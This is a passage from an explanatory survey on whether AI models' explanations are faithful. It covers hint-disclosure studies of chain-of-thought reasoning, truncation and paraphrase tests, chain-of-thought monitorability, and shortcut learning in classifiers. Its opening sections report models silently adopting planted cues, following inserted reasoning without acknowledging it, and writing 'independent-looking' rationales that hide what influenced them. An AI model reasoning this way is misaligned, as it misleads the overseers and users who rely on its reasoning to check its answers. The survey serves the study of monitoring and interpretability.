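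Young used the same six kinds of hint and found higher disclosure rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average over 10,276 hint-influenced answers was 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hint 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate in Anthropic's study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Disclosure rates depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so rates from different studies are not comparable.

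The results depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young scored the same reasoning in two ways. In the first, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, phrase search and panel |
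|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint arises because a phrase search counts a mention of the professor as disclosure even when the reasoning then gives other grounds for the answer. Model rankings also depend on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the phrase search and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

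With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, models disclosed hints that involved rule-breaking more often than hints that exerted social pressure. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high disclosure rate for one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence that a model will disclose another kind.

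People who see only a model's final answer miss most of its acknowledgements of hints. A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar split in 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer. Only the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of these cases, and neither text did in 11.8%.

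Hints in an exam question are also unusually conspicuous. When a language model works as an agent, it may learn about a user from an email or file retrieved with a tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this with 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received evidence of the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. This evidence appeared in either the user's message or a tool result.

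Gema and colleagues counted an answer only if the same model had taken no firm position on the same question without the cue. They also required the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. All 15 models stated this decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. They also stated it less often when the cue came from a tool result than from a user message, even with identical wording. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

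A low disclosure rate matters less if the model rarely follows the cue. Gema and colleagues therefore also report

$$\text{silent adoption}=f\,(1-v),$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $v$ is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision. If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of these state the decision, silent adoption is $0.5\times 0.4=20\%$. OLMo's models seldom followed cues from tools, so their silent adoption stayed low despite their poor disclosure. Some silent answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, because the control does not establish that the cue caused each match.

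Instructing the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between user messages and tool results in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, silent adoption of cues in the user's message increased.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads the reasoning and judges whether a planted cue affected the answer. The second model's judgements were less accurate for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty. In a test called Health Queries: Patient Opinion, the problem remained even when the reasoning was long. The cue shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers in that test, however, cited the cue more often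 than Sol's did.

### Truncating, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Hint tests examine only influences the evaluator planted. Lanham and colleagues instead altered the model's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning averaged four sentences.

The researchers first cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the answer is the same without the remaining sentences, those sentences did not determine it. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without any written reasoning, the model correctly answered 96% of the easiest science questions, compared with 28% of the algebra problems.

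Researchers also inserted mistakes into a model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct share is 7.2%. Another model changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Here the written calculation affected the answer. When the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it later.

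Two further tests checked whether the reasoning helped the model in ways a reader could not see. Replacing the text with rows of dots gave the model extra computation without content, and accuracy did not improve. Having another model paraphrase the reasoning would remove any information hidden in the exact wording, but accuracy stayed almost the same. For this model, the benefit of the reasoning seemed to come from its meaning.

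Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the largest model's. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks, but the measurement supports only the narrower conclusion that the larger model depended less on the text. A person who knows an answer by heart can still correctly explain why it is right, and Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the answer is settled may be faithful. They had no independent record of the model's process to compare with the text.

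Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced models' written steps with random ones. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed on addition, from 99.8% to 99.4%, but fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication. GPT-4 thus relied on its written steps for multiplication but very little for addition. DeepSeek-R1 relied on them for both, since random steps cut its accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8% on addition and from 99% to 65.2% on multiplication. According to Fu and colleagues, training by reward brings models like R1 closer to genuine reasoning. But R1 also left out many of the hints that changed its answers, so a model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when its answers depend on it.

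*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combines the two approaches. It inserts text into a model's reasoning that tells it to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein, and gives an invented justification. It then checks whether the model reports the influence. The models followed the inserted text without acknowledging it.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends using several tests together because each detects a different fault. Hints can reveal justifications made up after the fact, truncation and corruption can reveal text that the answer does not depend on, and paraphrasing can reveal information hidden in the wording. The paper's audit, which runs to mid-October 2026, found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a full set of tests.

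### Omission and falsehood

Suppose a model changes its diagnosis from A to B after reading that a professor favours B. Its written reasoning might include the professor's view, contain only an argument from the symptoms, or include a false claim that the professor's view played no part. An argument only from the symptoms omits the professor's influence, but every sentence in it may be true. Hint tests usually count both the omission and the false claim as unfaithful.

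Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that does not mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text cannot report everything that happens in a large network. In their hint tests on three small models, the reasoning for at least 80% of the influenced answers was classed as unfaithful in every setting. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the models had been using text that the hint test classed as unfaithful.

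Zaman and Srivastava also generated many samples of reasoning for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint rose to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the rise as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete. However, if each sample independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time ($1-0.9^{16}$). A model can therefore score high even if most of its samples never mention the hint, and a user normally reads only one sample. Extra samples made little difference in these models for hints in attached data or visual markers.

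Their most informative experiment separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning written in response to it, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. They compute

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\bigr],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\bigr].$$

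The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added and the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the original reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the probability is 0.10 originally, 0.30 with only the hint added, and 0.45 with only the reasoning replaced. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor.

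This shows that the reasoning helped to produce the answer and wasn't just added afterwards, but that doesn't make it a good explanation for every purpose. The hint had shaped an argument that appeared to rest only on the facts of the question, and a reader would have no reason to suspect it. Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to check. A reader checking a calculation can ignore an unmentioned professor if each step is valid, but one checking whether an applicant's sex affected a hiring decision needs to know about the kind of influence that the text may leave out.

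Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. The language model they used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. But their results from altering the reasoning still held when they kept only cases in which none of the hint's words appeared.

Another defence of written reasoning applies to tasks that a model cannot do without it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) state a version of this defence in their title, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. If a model must write down intermediate results to solve a problem, those results must appear in the text in some form. GPT-4's sharp drop in performance on multiplication supports this. But the argument does not cover most hints, because copying a professor's answer requires no intermediate steps. A model's written reasoning could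 therefore reliably show how it multiplied two numbers but omit why it favoured one diagnosis.

The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI published the results in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol solved problems that take a human 3.6 minutes half the time, while GPT-6 Astra did the same for problems that take 30.9 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data.

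## Being right for the right reasons

A faithful explanation shows what a model relied on, and someone must then judge whether that was a good basis for the output. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) calls a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

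### Spurious features and shortcuts

Nobody would defend the newsgroup classifier's use of the word "Posting", but other cases are less clear and call for an exact definition. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) starts from a task, which maps some input features to a target. Someone specifies which of the input features, $F_{\text{relevant}}$, solve the task in the intended way. A feature $f_i$ is then spurious for the target $f_j$ if

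$$f_i\notin F_{\text{relevant}}\quad\text{and}\quad c(f_i,f_j)>0,$$

where $c$ measures correlation on a scale from 0 to 1. A shortcut also requires the model to rely on that correlation, and a model may ignore a spurious feature in its training data. The strength of the correlation doesn't matter, and even a perfect one can be spurious.

Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from sampling. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so a larger random sample of photographs would show the same pattern. But if a photographer who signs every picture happened to supply all the waterbirds in a dataset, the signature would predict the label only in that dataset. Better sampling would remove that correlation.

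Models learn shortcuts because training rewards correct labels regardless of how the model reaches them. This tends to happen when the spurious feature is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant ones. A very large model may also memorise the few exceptions to the shortcut, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and never learn to recognise the birds.

### When is a reason wrong?

The task, not the definition, determines which features are relevant. If the task is to recognise birds by their appearance, a classifier that looks for water is taking a shortcut, and it will fail on a duck in a field. If the user wants to classify by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's own features are spurious. The photographs and labels could be the same in both cases, so analysing the data alone cannot show which features are relevant.

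Models for diagnosing pneumonia have relied on tags in X-rays that identify the hospital. Suppose 30% of the chest X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, and 5% of those from another. The tag then improves predictions at both hospitals because it indicates how common the disease is at each. An administrator forecasting demand for beds could reasonably use it. But a radiologist wants to know what one patient's lungs show, so the tag is the wrong reason for a diagnosis even where it raises accuracy. At a third hospital, it may be useless or misleading.

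The best-known case concerns the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. One system learned readable rules, including that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

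Suppose asthmatic patients have a 20% chance of dying if they stay at home and a 5% chance in intensive care, and the average patient's risk is 11%. Nearly all the asthmatic patients in the records received intensive care, so an accurate model predicts a risk of about 5% for them, which is below average. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatic patients the intensive care that lowered their risk. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not reveal the danger, because nearly all the asthmatic patients among them also received intensive care.

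Asthma is relevant to pneumonia, so it doesn't fit the definition of a spurious feature. The fault is that the model predicts risk under the care patients actually received, whereas the admission decision depends on their risk without that care. A model can thus use a relevant feature for the wrong reason, though the same reason may be right for another purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for actuarial use, since an insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

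The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and its researchers knew several ways to correct their error about asthma. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, in which they could see and change the weight on asthma.

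Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so that a doctor can inspect each part. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and two less readable methods. It contained the asthma pattern and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the 1990s team missed the chest pain pattern because its rule-based system learned no rule about it.

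Doctors can repair the new model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. If they delete it, the model gives asthmatic patients the same risk as otherwise similar patients without asthma, which still understates their risk at home. To redraw it, they must judge how much risk to add, with little evidence to go on because so few asthmatic patients in the records went without intensive care.

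Experts cannot always tell whether a model is right for the right reasons. In Caruana and colleagues' model, predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. They suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, by changing people's activity, insurance and access to care. They are less sure about the second, which could reflect doctors treating very old patients differently or be an artefact of the model. They propose checking whether it persists in another sample.

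### Partial inputs and contrasting pairs

Once someone has decided which reasons would be wrong, several tests can detect them without an explanation method. The simplest withholds the part of the input that the task requires. In natural language inference, for example, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not reveal the answer.

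Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small language model on a standard dataset for natural language inference (NLI). It reached 89.4% accuracy when given both the premise and the hypothesis. The same architecture, trained only on hypotheses, reached 61.6%, while chance is 33.3%. People wrote the hypotheses in ways that reveal the labels. An easy way to contradict "A boy in a large pool" is to write "Nobody is in a pool", and the phrase "nobody is" appears in 1,784 hypotheses, all labelled as contradictions. To write something true, people often made the premise more general, turning a dog in a field into an animal outside.

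Román Jaimes argues that researchers should compare models with 61.6% instead of chance. That is a sensible baseline for the dataset, but it doesn't show that a model with access to both sentences uses the shortcut, since the model may reach the same answers by comparing them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) concluded that language inference models can ignore the premise but do not. A low score on partial inputs would not rule out shortcuts either, because a model might predict entailment whenever the sentences share many words, which it can only do by seeing both.

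To test the full model with contrasting pairs, Román Jaimes had a language model edit premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the edit moved two boys on a trampoline indoors. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer to both versions and get at least one wrong. The original model answered both versions correctly in 63.5% of pairs, compared with about 80% ($0.894^2$) if it had been right 89.4% of the time on each version independently. It therefore made more errors on the pairs than its ordinary error rate would suggest.

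Further training on a mix of such pairs and ordinary examples raised the score to 81.0% and left ordinary accuracy at 88.4%. Both the training and test pairs targeted phrases that give labels away, so the improvement may not extend to other shortcuts.

### From a pattern in the data to reliance by the model

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for shortcuts in text classifiers and then test whether a given model uses them. They applied their procedure to BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models they had trained on a language inference dataset called MNLI. They chose these models because earlier research had identified some of the shortcuts each one takes.

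First, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, such as the hypothesis containing "no", "not" or "never". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after duplicates were removed and the code was checked and repaired.

A statistical filter then looks for patterns associated with a label, using the *odds ratio*, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A pattern's odds ratio must be sufficiently high and statistically significant in two different parts of the data. Ravuru and Srivastava merged patterns that tended to occur together, then kept the ten highest-scoring ones.

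The next step examines the *counter-evidence group*, the examples in which the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it predicts. For negation, these are pairs with a negated hypothesis that is not a contradiction. The procedure measures how often the model still predicts the associated label $k$:

$$r_{\text{present}}=P\bigl(\hat y=k\mid b(x)=1,\ y\neq k\bigr),$$

where $b(x)=1$ means that the pattern is present, $y$ is the correct label and $\hat y$ the model's prediction. A model that uses negation as a shortcut should call these pairs contradictions more often than it does pairs without negation. All ten patterns passed this check on both models. It does not prove reliance, however, because pairs with negation may simply be harder.

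To test reliance directly, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks that the correct label is unchanged. The procedure then computes the change in the probability of the associated label,

$$\Delta p=p(k\mid x^{\text{edited}})-p(k\mid x).$$

It counts the model as relying on the pattern if the average probability falls by more than a small threshold and the fall is statistically significant. It confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs. The table lists five of the patterns.

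| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change after removal (percentage points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| The sentences contain opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
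| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a model does not necessarily use a strong association in the data. The RoBERTa results support this, since removing three patterns that BERT used had almost no effect on RoBERTa. The last row is weaker evidence because its pattern seems to have failed for lack of statistical significance. Its average fall of 7.4 points is larger than for two patterns that passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to detect an effect.

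An audit of 100 accepted edits also found that six had changed the correct label. Errors at that rate could by themselves lower the average probability by up to six points, so the results for word overlap are more reliable than those for negation. When an example contained several patterns, the edit removed them together, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the procedure on film reviews, where it found words such as "terrible" and "excellent". It could test 13 of these patterns and confirmed none. They consider this the correct result, because such words express the sentiment that the task is about. The edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so they tested whether a particular word mattered beyond its meaning, not whether the model used the word at all.

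On a dataset of online comments, the procedure confirmed all ten patterns it had selected for a classifier of toxic language. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43.0 points, which suggests a shortcut. Removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it the most, by 66.8 points, but insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. The procedure can establish that a model relies on a pattern, but people have to decide whether the model should rely on it.

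Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed patterns to retrain the models. On HANS, a test designed to expose reliance on shared words, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, which is further evidence that the shortcut was affecting its answers. The procedure cannot find shortcuts, such as a writing style, that are hard to express as a simple true-or-false rule.

### Irrelevant conditions in mathematics problems

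For a model that solves problems, researchers can add information that should make no difference. Fu and colleagues did this with MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One problem defines $f(x)=\frac{3x-2}{x-2}$ and asks for $f(-2)+f(-1)+f(0)$. The altered version adds "and given that $a=7$ and $b=-5$", which leaves the answer at $\frac{14}{3}$. They measure the relative drop in accuracy,

$$\Delta\%=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{original}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{original}}}.$$

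A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 45% has a relative drop of 25%. Dividing the drop by the original accuracy makes it easier to compare strong and weak models.

Fu and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters by rewarding it for correct final answers. This reduced the relative drop in its accuracy on problems altered to include irrelevant numbers from 39% to about 17%. They also tested distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. With the same base model and training problems, distillation gave higher accuracy on the original problems but lower accuracy on the altered ones. A ranking based only on the original problems would therefore have favoured the distilled model, even though irrelevant numbers misled it more.

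During training by reward, the model tended to rely more on its written reasoning and less on misleading remarks in the prompt when the drops were smaller. The correlation was −0.68, but it was not statistically significant at the 5% level ($p=0.065$) because there were few training stages to compare.

A large drop does not show which shortcut the model used. The model may have matched the problem to a familiar type and used every number, or it may have reasonably assumed, as people who take exams learn to do, that a stated condition must matter.

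### Training against wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues went beyond testing and built the judgement about reasons into training. An expert fills in a table $A$, where $A_{nd}=1$ means that feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$. Training then minimises

$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

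The first term is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct class $k$ a low probability $\hat y_{nk}$. The middle term penalises the model when a small change in a marked feature would alter the sum of its log probabilities over the classes. The last term, weight decay, keeps the parameters $\theta_i$ small. If $A$ contains only zeros, the middle term is zero and training proceeds as usual.

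The setting $\lambda_1$ controls the strength of the penalty for wrong reasons. Developers normally choose such settings by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but this fails when those data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two terms of the loss function similar in size. If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the model learns too little from the labels and does no better than guessing.

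Ross and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the square's shade revealed the digit, and in testing it was random. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. When they marked the squares in $A$, accuracy was about the same as on digits without squares.

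When nobody knows the wrong reasons in advance, researchers can train one model, mark the features with the largest gradients, and train another that avoids them. Repeating this produces several models, which an expert still has to compare and choose between. On the digits, the second model already avoided the squares, but some later ones began to use them again.

The penalty applies only to small changes around the training examples. Ross and colleagues note that gradients can be zero far from the boundary between classes, so a small gradient there does not guarantee that the model ignores the feature.

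### Does penalising wrong reasons produce right ones?

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that penalising a model for using the wrong reasons often does not make it use the right ones. The model may find another wrong reason, and listing every possible mistake is harder than pointing to the right reason. Developers who already know the spurious feature could remove it from the data. Tao and Shokri also argue that attributions are unreliable guides to what a model uses, and that the penalty can pull the parameters in the opposite direction from the labels and stall training.

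Their alternative marks the part of each image that justifies the label, such as the beak that distinguishes two similar species of bird. Training alternates between two stages. The network first learns from the labels as usual. An added layer then learns to make the network's internal features for the whole image resemble its features for the marked part alone.

Tao and Shokri compared the methods on small datasets, training 30 models in each ordinary setting. One task was to distinguish between simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, and cats, which had round ones. In some tests, they marked the training images, but not the test images, with coloured or plain squares that revealed the label.

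| Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Marked right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 foxes and cats | 62.1% | 60.1% | 79.9% |
| 100 triangles pointing up or down | 68.7% | 64.3% | 87.4% |
| 60 birds | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| 100 foxes and cats, with squares | 57.0% | 60.1% | 72.7% |
| 100 triangles, with squares | 60.6% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| 60 birds, with squares | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

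The gradient penalty helped somewhat with the birds, although accuracy varied so much between models that the gain is uncertain. On the drawings, it made little difference or did harm. Tao and Shokri also checked the reasons without attributions, by testing the fox and cat models on bare triangles and circles, which a model can classify only if it has learned the rule about heads. With 100 training images, accuracy was 62.3% with labels only, 60.6% with the gradient penalty and 81.3% with marked right reasons.

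These results limit the claim by Ross and colleagues but do not overturn it. Their digit dataset was large enough for a network to learn the digits once it stopped using the squares. With 100 drawings, a network may not find the right rule even if the penalty blocks a wrong one. But scarce data may not be the whole explanation, because on 1,000 foxes and cats with revealing squares, the penalty still gave only 60.5%, against 60.1% for labels only.

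Pointing the model to the right reason did not fully solve the problem either. Tao and Shokri's method reached 90.3% when trained on 1,000 ordinary images of foxes and cats, but 72.8% when the training images contained the squares. They acknowledge that the method cannot force a model to use only the right reasons.

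## Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

Most tests for whether a model relies on a shortcut require someone to name the suspected feature first. UNMASK automates the search, but only for patterns that fit in a short piece of code. Explanations could reveal other shortcuts, because if a model relies on a feature that nobody has thought of, a faithful explanation will include it and a reader might notice.

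### Snow, source tags and padding

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations could reveal a shortcut, using a classifier they had deliberately made bad. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, so it labelled almost any animal in snow a wolf. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got eight right but mislabelled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME explanations of the same predictions.

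The number of students who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. However, the task was easy because snow is conspicuous, both mistakes pointed to it, and 12 students had thought of it without any explanation. No comparison group answered twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from seeing the photographs a second time.

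Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found shortcuts that nobody had planted. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. One shortcut was in an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the classifier often recognised horses by a source tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

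Reading maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes a map for every image in a class, measures how similar each pair of maps is, and groups the similar ones. A person then needs to look at only a few maps from each group. For horses, SpRAy found four groups: a horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

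SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in a neural network trained on the same photographs. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the borders to make the pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) later adapted the method to larger datasets by plotting the maps in two dimensions, where an analyst can see the clusters.

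These discoveries show that explanations can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, but not how often they miss one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and groups of very uneven size. In most of their datasets, each of the rarest groups had only eight of the 800 training images. If a model uses the same shortcut for nearly every image in a class, there may be too few contrasting maps to form a visible cluster.

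### Planting a shortcut

To measure how often an explanation misses a shortcut, researchers need a model whose shortcut they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such models by contaminating the training data. One task was to estimate a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray. They pasted a hospital tag onto all the training X-rays from one of the five stages, pre-puberty, and trained a network on the altered data. In other versions, they used stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

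They confirmed each network's reliance on the planted signal with a *spurious score*:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f)=P\bigl(f(x^{+c})=j\mid f(x)\neq j\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is an image without the signal, $x^{+c}$ is the same image with signal $c$ added, and $j$ is the class linked to the signal. Suppose a model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag changes its prediction to pre-puberty for 90 of them. Its score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues classed a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

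They then compared explanations from faulty and normal models in three ways:

- *Detection of a known signal* compares the faulty model's map for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. High similarity is good.
- *Detection of an unknown signal* compares the faulty and normal models' maps for an untagged image. High similarity is bad, because nothing about the faulty model's map would raise concern.
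- *False alarms* arise when the normal model's map for a tagged image resembles the faulty model's map or the ideal map. High similarity is bad, because the map suggests reliance on a tag that the normal model ignores.

They measured the similarity of feature attributions with an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

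| Signal and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: unknown signal (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm, against the faulty model's map (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, against the ideal map (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
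| Blur: known signal (higher is better) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for normal models than for faulty ones (0.76 versus 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until someone removes the tag and checks whether the output changes.

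The methods failed to reveal the blurred background as a shortcut, even though the evaluators knew about it. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influence a model's prediction, and a blur has no outline to highlight.

The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues say that no method conclusively detected them. Yet for three of the four methods, the similarity between the faulty and normal models' maps was at most 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the maps did look different. This difference would be little help in practice, because an auditor usually has no normal model to compare against and the map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image.

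Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept vectors, which detected the tag and the stripes when the evaluators tested for them specifically. They gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps but missed the blur. When the evaluators tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results did not distinguish the faulty models from the normal ones.

A third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on an output. It exposed the tag only if the evaluator chose a tagged test image. One common quality score for such rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This score was higher for faulty models, so it could give people false confidence in them.

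### What 200 people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

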